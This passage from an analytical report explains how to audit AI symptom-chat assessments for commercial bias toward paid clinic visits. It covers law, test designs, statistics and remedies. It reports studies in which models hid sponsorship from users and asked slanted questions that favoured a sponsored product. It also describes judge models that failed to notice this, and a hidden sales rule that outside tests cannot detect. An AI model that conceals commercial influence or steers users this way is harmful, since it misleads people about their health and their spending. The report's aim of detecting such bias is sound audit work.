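| Anti-Kickback Statute | No referral payment to an outsider; exempts pay to employees | Applies if a federal program may pay for the care |
| State bans on paid referrals | Usually no payment to prohibit | May apply even to cash visits |
| FTC Act | Bans misleading claims about the result or the advice | Same, and silence about the fee is riskier |
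| Medical device rules | May apply, but don't cover income | May apply, but don't cover income |
| Utah's mental health law | Doesn't apply to a sore throat | Doesn't apply to a sore throat |

The fiduciary duty of investment advisers and the bar rules don't apply in either case, and the AI Act matters only if the chat is available in the EU. The clinic's doctors owe their patients proper care, but that duty has little effect on an unnecessary visit, because a doctor who examines the throat and correctly finds nothing to treat has done nothing wrong.

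Kickback laws target hidden payments that corrupt someone the patient believes is independent. A company that refers users to its own services makes no such payment, and a law against profiting from one's own referrals would make it hard for dentists to fill the cavities they find. The federal self-referral law does, though, restrict when doctors can send Medicare patients for lab tests, scans and certain other services in which the doctors have a financial interest. It doesn't cover ordinary office visits, and it was written for referrals by physicians, not chatbots.

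HHS OIG has also approved referrals to a provider's own services in at least one setting. In April 2025 it issued a favorable opinion to a community health center that planned to identify people who needed primary care while providing them with social services, and then book appointments for them at the center or with a local provider. Such centers exist to serve people who have trouble getting care, so the opinion offers limited reassurance to a company that sells $39 visits.

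Kickback law could still apply to the clinic in the example. If its doctor orders a test for a Medicare patient and the laboratory pays the clinic for the referral, the statute applies even though the patient paid cash for the visit. The "one company" may also be two separate businesses. Many states restrict who can employ doctors, and telehealth companies often manage a separate practice that a doctor owns. Payments between the two businesses then need legal review, although an ordinary management fee can be lawful.

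If the clinic avoids those payments, the FTC Act is the main restraint on it. To bring a case, the FTC would need to show that the chat gave a misleading impression, for example by overstating the chance of illness or presenting a sales target as medical advice. It could check the stated chances against the outcomes of real cases, but to show that the advice reflected a sales target, it would probably need the clinic's instructions to the model, test results and emails.

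## How to audit a free assessment for commercial bias

The operator of a symptom chat may set the referral threshold at 12% instead of 20% out of caution or for profit, and nobody can tell which by counting referrals.

An auditor needs two versions of the assessment that differ only in whether the operator earns money from referrals. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) define commercial influence as the chance of an outcome with a commercial intervention minus the chance without it, for the same user in the same situation. In a free assessment, that outcome is a referral. If the system refers 35% of a set of patients when the operator earns this income and 30% of the same patients when it doesn't, the income accounts for five percentage points, regardless of how cautious the system is without it.

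### The trade-off behind a threshold

An auditor can convert any referral threshold into the ratio of cost to benefit it implies and ask the operator to defend that ratio. For an assessment that serves only the user, a threshold of t makes sense if the cost of an unneeded visit is t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a needed one. A threshold of 0.20 implies a ratio of 1 to 4, and 0.12 implies about 1 to 7. If an unneeded visit costs the user $50, a threshold of 0.12 is right only if a needed visit is worth about $367, rather than the $200 assumed earlier.

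A ratio of 1 to 7 doesn't prove commercial bias by itself, since doctors disagree about the right ratio and a dangerous illness justifies a far more lopsided one. Different ratios for the same symptoms are harder to justify when only the payment differs. Doctronic's public users pay $39 for a visit, while employees covered by its monthly plans pay nothing extra, so an assessment that served users would refer the employees slightly more readily. If it referred the public more readily, Doctronic would have to explain the difference some other way.

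Amazon's offer of five free visits to Prime members allows a similar test. The sixth visit costs $29, which gives the member a reason to be choosier and Amazon a reason to recommend it more. Recommendations should therefore become less frequent after the fifth visit if Health AI follows the member's interest, and more frequent if it follows Amazon's. If Health AI doesn't know how many free visits a member has left, it can't treat the sixth differently, but it could still recommend visits too readily to everyone.

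### Tests from outside

Outsiders can test the service without the operator's help. They enter the same case into the live service many times, changing one detail that affects the operator's income but not the patient's health. For example, the person with a sore throat is a cleaner without insurance in one version and an executive with a generous plan in another. Testers can also send identical messages when the clinic shows a five-minute wait and when it shows a three-hour wait, to check whether the service refers more people when doctors are idle. The displayed wait is a better sign of spare staff than the time of day alone, since a sensible assistant might tell someone at 3 a.m. to wait until morning.

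Trained human testers can go on to the paid visit to see whether the doctor repeats the chat's advice. That takes up a real appointment, so most tests should stop before booking.

Income is a tricky detail to vary, because models change their medical advice with it even when nothing is being sold. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues in which nine models handled 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same medical facts. The models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found that the odds of its ten models recommending a mental health assessment were about 1.5 times as high for low-income patients as for the comparison group. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three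 Chinese models and found cases in which changing only the patient's income or insurance shifted the chance of a model listing the experts' preferred diagnosis by more than ten percentage points.

To separate the effect of a clinic's changes from differences already present in the underlying model, an auditor can give the same cases to a tool that sells nothing, ideally one built on the same model. Suppose a clinic's chatbot refers 45% of patients who seem rich and 35% of those who seem poor, while the model without the clinic's changes refers 42% and 36%. The model already has a gap of six percentage points, so the clinic's changes account for at most four of the chatbot's ten. A public service such as England's 111 online is a weaker comparison because it differs from the clinic's chatbot in much more than its funding.

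Testers should use the website or app that customers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of shopping advice, put 117 real questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, through the public website and the API, the connection that software developers use. When ChatGPT's website and API were given the same question moments apart, the sources they displayed shared only 12.0% of their web domains on average. The website didn't show which model it was using, so the gap may partly reflect different models, but an auditor who tested only the API could still miss what customers see.

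A single screenshot is weak evidence of commercial bias because answers can vary when a question is repeated. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question on ChatGPT's website, only about 18% of the products named in two answers appeared in both. This figure slightly understates the agreement because they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A referral is a simpler outcome than a list of phones and may vary less, but auditors should measure that variation before comparing referrals between patients.

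Outside tests can detect a difference in a model's answers without showing what caused it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. By adjusting a model's word probabilities as it writes, an operator can match the output of any other model, as long as the first model could have produced the same words. A neutral model with a hidden sales rule can therefore give the same answers as a model trained to sell. Outside tests would also miss a bias that raised referrals equally for rich and poor patients at every hour, which can be found only by removing the operator's income from the system.

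### Rerunning the cases without the income

An inside test needs a working copy of the whole service, including its instructions, its booking tool and the price information it receives. The auditor runs each case on the service as offered to users, then with the commercial instruction, the booking tool and the price information removed one at a time and in every combination, for eight versions in total. Comparing the results shows whether the instruction has an effect alone or only when the model can also offer an appointment.

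Deleting the commercial instruction can mislead the auditor, because even harmless-looking changes to the instructions can shift a model's advice, as Hua and colleagues found. A better test replaces the instruction with a neutral one of similar length, and the clinic's booking tool with one that lists several providers, including free ones. The auditor can also reverse the incentive by telling the model that each visit costs the clinic $30. If referrals fall, the model is responding to the clinic's finances, since the patients are the same.

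General chatbots need another check because other companies can influence their advice. Qiu and Mei point out that an assistant's choice of outside tool can exclude every competitor before the user sees any options. For example, a chatbot connected to one booking service will offer only that service's doctors. Businesses can also influence the answer through the web pages a chatbot reads, without paying the operator. Running the cases with web search off helps separate that influence from the operator's own.

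The auditor has to rerun the whole conversation, because the questions can be biased even when the conclusion follows fairly from the answers. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with a simulated shopper and two products with different strengths. One model wrote a question for the shopper, and another chose a product without being told which was sponsored. A mild commercial instruction to the first model changed none of the 40 choices. When Li instructed it to write a question about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product's share of the choices rose from 40% to 70%.

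An AI judge checked 20 of the final answers that followed these slanted questions and rated them all consistent with what the shopper had said. It detected the slant only when it also rated the questions, marking all 20 as one-sided. Li invented the products and the shoppers' preferences, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real services. A symptom chat could slant its questions in the same way by asking about fever and swollen glands but never about a cough or runny nose, which often point to an ordinary cold.

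If a model was trained on paid bookings, any bias from that training remains after all these removals, so the auditor would also have to run the same cases on a copy saved before that training. The company that trained the model can provide that copy, but a clinic that rents its model from a developer may not be able to.

### Company records

An operator's records can show why it changed the assessment. The auditor should find out which measure decided each A/B test. Suppose that in 40 tests, one wording brought more bookings and the other led users to better decisions. If the operator chose the wording with more bookings 36 times, it has been optimizing the assessment for income, whatever its stated goal. Many operators will have measured only bookings, so nothing else could have decided their tests.

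The auditor should examine training targets and bonuses just as closely, because a product manager who earns a bonus for bookings has a personal reason to prefer the alarming wording. The auditor should also compare the date of every change to the referral threshold with the dates of changes in prices, staffing and contracts. If the threshold fell from 0.20 to 0.12 in the week the clinic hired more doctors, someone should be able to produce a medical reason written before the change.

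Camargo proposes that operators sign every change to a system's settings and record it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Secure hardware could then confirm which settings the system actually used. This would prove that a clinic had used a setting of 0.12 since the first of the month, but not that the setting was acceptable. Camargo notes this limit about such proofs in general.

Records are least reliable when people expect someone to read them. For example, a Practice Fusion sales employee kept the expected return out of a written proposal. The auditor should therefore rerun the cases through the assessment even when the emails look innocent.

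### What happened to the patients

Outcome tests compare the assessment's advice with what doctors later found. The first check is calibration. Independent doctors judge the cases, because the clinic's own records may be biased too.

As the economic models showed, a system can pass that check and still sell unneeded visits by lumping different patients together. An auditor can look for this by comparing patients who were given the same estimate. Suppose the system tells 4,000 people that they have a 50% chance of needing a doctor. If their chat answers show that half of them had a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the system left out information it had. The reason could be poor design or an attempt to sell more visits, but either way 2,000 people could have learned that they probably didn't need one.

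To check a clinic's referral threshold, an auditor should examine the patients who only narrowly qualified for referral. The share of all paid visits that were needed is a poor measure of the threshold because it includes patients who were obviously ill. Suppose a clinic states a threshold of 0.20, and 45% of all the patients it referred needed a visit. If independent doctors find that only 12% of the narrowly referred patients needed one, the clinic is in effect operating at 0.12, either because it lowered the threshold or because its estimates are too high. A sample of 400 such visits would measure the 12% to within about three percentage points.

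Economists have used similar reasoning to study doctors. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* uses how often diagnostic scans find a problem to separate a doctor's general tendency to order scans from differences in how much patients stand to benefit.

Outcome tests leave out most of the people the system told to stay at home, because nobody examines them. Follow-up messages help, but people who recovered may not reply. It is better to offer free visits to a random sample of patients just below the referral threshold. If a $39 visit brings the clinic a $20 margin, it costs $19 to provide, so 300 free visits would cost $5,700. These visits would show how many patients the system misses, which the auditor needs to know before recommending a higher threshold.

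### Separating skill from preference

The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu faced a similar problem with radiologists who check chest X-rays for pneumonia. Some radiologists diagnose it far more often than others, perhaps because they fear missing a case or because they read X-rays badly. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022) relies on the fact that hospitals assigned patients to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix.

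Chan and colleagues compared how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia with how often the radiologist missed it, counting a miss when a patient left without the diagnosis and soon turned out to have the disease. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. If they differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed less, so they must also differ in skill. The researchers estimate that skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates.

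A radiologist who considers a missed pneumonia much worse than a false alarm, and who can't read X-rays very precisely, will sensibly diagnose more patients to be safe. Two radiologists who weigh these errors the same way can therefore have different diagnosis rates if one is more skilled than the other.

An auditor can compare several assessments by giving them similar patients. Suppose assessment A refers 30% of patients and misses 4% of those who need care. Assessment B, which refers 40% and misses 2%, could have the same judgment as A but a lower threshold for referral. Assessment C refers 40% but misses 6%, so its judgment is poorer than A's, and its operator should improve the model before anyone debates the threshold. This comparison doesn't show whether B's operator is cautious or wants the fees, so the auditor still has to test whether changing the payment changes the referrals.

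### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in referrals from 30% to 35%. The usual standards are 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. With different patients in the two versions, each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

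independent cases, or 2,740 in total. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To test whether a gap between rich and poor patients is five points larger at the clinic than in the plain model, the auditor would need roughly twice as many cases in each of four groups, because each of the four rates adds its own error.

Giving both versions the same cases usually means far fewer are needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that some cases are easier to refer than others, and that this variation cancels out when the two versions are compared on each case. Suppose that in 7% of cases the commercial version refers the user and the other version sends them home, and in 2% the reverse happens. The difference is still five points, but about 275 cases are enough. Pairing would not reduce the number if the two versions' answers were unrelated.

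Repeating a case helps only up to a point, because repeats average out the randomness in a model's answers but don't add patients. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points when each model answers once and 7.5 points when each answers ten times. By Miller's formula, no number of repeats would lower the smallest detectable difference below about 6.6 points.

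Counting repeated runs of a case as separate patients makes a result look much more certain than it is. If an auditor runs 100 cases 14 times each, the 1,400 answers may seem to meet the target of 1,370. But if answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only about as much information as 187 independent cases. The same problem applies to copies of a case that differ only in the patient's race or sex. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

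An auditor who compares many ages, incomes and symptoms will also find differences by chance. Twenty comparisons at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average, so the auditor should choose the main comparison before seeing any results. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that handles pairing, repeated answers and corrections for multiple comparisons. When Chandrahas used it to recheck a published ranking of nine language models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer statistically significant.

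### Three errors that nobody noticed

Even with enough cases, an error in the measuring software can ruin the result. When Maier and colleagues first tried to reproduce the flight-booking experiment from its written description, they made three such errors, none of which caused an obvious failure.

One replication used another language model as a judge to classify the answers and limited its reply to 64 tokens. The judge used all 64 on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every case as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, instead of the roughly 65% expected from the original results.

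Some of the tested models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning, and the software saved an empty reply that the judge never saw.

The judge also read the models' private reasoning, which sometimes repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the operator's instructions, and concluded that the user had been told about the sponsorship. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

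Maier and colleagues found these errors only because they had published figures to compare with. Someone auditing a clinic for the first time would have no such figures, and an operator that measured a 4.7% rate would have little reason to look for an error.

The results also depended on which model judged the replies. Of the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o classified 47% as sponsored recommendations, an open-weight model 65%, and GPT-4o-mini 71%. This 24-point range is almost five times the rise in referrals that the auditor in the earlier example hopes to detect.

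A judge that is equally inaccurate for both versions makes a real difference between them look smaller. If it misclassifies one answer in ten, a true rise from 30% to 35% looks like a rise from 34% to 38%, and the auditor needs about 2,260 cases per version instead of 1,370. A judge that treats a booking link as a sign of a referral is worse, because only the commercial version has the link, so the judge's errors can create a false difference. Doctors should therefore classify a sample of answers from each version by hand, with links and prices removed. The auditor should also count empty replies and mix in some answers whose correct classification is already known.

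Auditors need a rule for classifying conditional advice before they start scoring. "See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days" might count as home care or as a referral, and a judge that switches between the two can substantially skew the results in either direction.

### No neutral version of the wording

Removing the price and the booking link gives a clear comparison for referrals, but it doesn't show what a neutral result would look like. Someone has to decide whether to mention the 92 people who recover before or after the eight who need a prescription, and how much space to give each group. Qiu and Mei note that commercial framing is hard to distinguish from a model's ordinary bias, because both work through emphasis and omission. They add that most quality measures catch factual errors but not missing alternatives.

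An auditor can compare the wording with and without the operator's income, which avoids having to define neutrality. If the booking link moves from the last line to the first only when the clinic earns from visits, the income has changed the wording, even if neither version is neutral. Camargo suggests asking for a comparison of two brands in both orders. Testers could similarly ask an assessment "Should I rest or see a doctor?" and "Should I see a doctor or rest?" and check whether it recommends the visit both times.

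These comparisons don't show which wording is better for users. To find out, the auditor can show each version to a few hundred randomly chosen people and ask how likely a person with these symptoms is to need a prescription. If the true figure is 8%, and readers answer 10% after one version and 25% after the other, the first is more informative. A company could also compare what users do, as long as it counts needed and unneeded visits separately. The survey has a weakness, because some people shown an accurate 8% may ignore a warning that applies to them. Wording that leaves people slightly too worried might then lead to better decisions, and an operator that sells visits will naturally favor that argument.

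An auditor can catch omissions with a checklist agreed in advance. For a sore throat, the checklist might require the assessment to state the chance of recovery without treatment, the signs that should change the plan, and at least one way to get help that earns the operator nothing.

### A protocol

A full audit of a symptom chat could combine these methods as follows.

1. Independent doctors write 300 cases, most of them close calls, and agree on the acceptable advice for each. The auditor fixes the main comparison, the judge's rules and the smallest difference that matters, here five points, and deposits the plan with an outside body.
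2. The auditor runs every case five times on four versions of the service: as sold, with neutral replacements for the commercial parts, with a purely cautious instruction, and with an instruction saying that each visit costs the clinic money. That makes 6,000 conversations.
3. Testers enter a random selection of the cases into the public website, without telling the operator when, and check that the results match those from the copy.
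4. Independent doctors review 400 paid visits from just above the threshold and 300 free visits from just below it.
5. The auditor reads the records of A/B tests, training targets, bonuses and threshold changes since the last audit.

The third step guards against an operator giving the auditor a less biased version than its customers use. At an assumed ten cents per conversation, the 6,000 runs would cost $600. Doctors' time would cost far more, since judging the cases alone would take 75 hours if three doctors each spent five minutes on every case.

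The auditor then has to decide whether a difference harmed users. Suppose replacing the commercial parts lowers referrals from 35% to 30%, which means 500 fewer visits among 10,000 users who follow the advice. Using the earlier values, a user gains $200 from a needed visit and loses $50 on an unneeded one, so users are better off without those visits only if fewer than 100 of the 500 were needed. If 200 were needed, the clinic's income pushed the system toward better advice, and the remedy should include improving the medical threshold as well as removing the income.

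Consumer groups and university researchers could do the third step today, if the service's terms and local law allow it. The other steps need the operator's consent or legal authority. Large customers are well placed to insist on an audit. For example, an employer that buys access for its staff can write one into the contract. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which brings independent audits and data access for researchers. Those audits cover broad risks to society, including risks to consumers, so they won't necessarily examine referrals. A clinic with 50,000 users is far too small to be designated.

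If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest much like the one under investigation. A regulator or customer could choose the auditor instead and bill the operator.

A yearly audit would miss changes the operator made in between. The operator should rerun the 300 cases after every change to the model, instructions, prices or booking tool, and keep the results for the auditor. A weekly run of 50 cases would be a poor substitute because, even with pairing and few answers moving the other way, it would reliably detect only a jump of about 17 points or more.

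### Remedies and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is to separate the assessment from the sale, so that the company giving the advice earns nothing from the visit. Someone else would then have to pay for the advice. A public body or charity could, but it would have its own budget to protect. Users would also lose some convenience, since the doctor might no longer receive the history from the chat.

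An operator can reduce some of the commercial bias by separating the assessment from the paid services within the company. Clinicians set the referral threshold without seeing booking figures, and the assessment gives its final advice before showing any price or appointment. This costs little, though the clinicians' salaries still come from a company that profits from bookings. The operator would also have to stop using A/B tests to choose the wording that produces the most bookings, since that would reintroduce the bias.

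An operator can stay in business while listing alternatives that earn it nothing, but its income will fall. A clinic could list the user's regular doctor, a free clinic and a nurse advice line next to its own $39 visit. A legal service could add a template letter and the small claims court. If 600 of 10,000 users would have booked a visit and a quarter of them choose an alternative, an operator with a $20 margin per visit loses $3,000. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, because sending a sick person to a closed clinic is worse than offering only the paid visit. Alternatives also don't help people who needed no help, since even a free appointment takes time and can cause worry.

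Charging for the assessment and selling visits at cost would also remove the incentive to refer, but the users the fee drove away might be the ones least able to get advice elsewhere.

Refunding unneeded visits could lead the clinic to refer too few people. In the earlier example, the clinic earns $20 on a needed visit and would lose $19 on a refunded one. If it cared only about profit, it would refer only people with at least a 49% chance of needing a doctor, far above the 20% threshold that serves users. Its doctors would also have a reason to find something wrong with everyone who came in.
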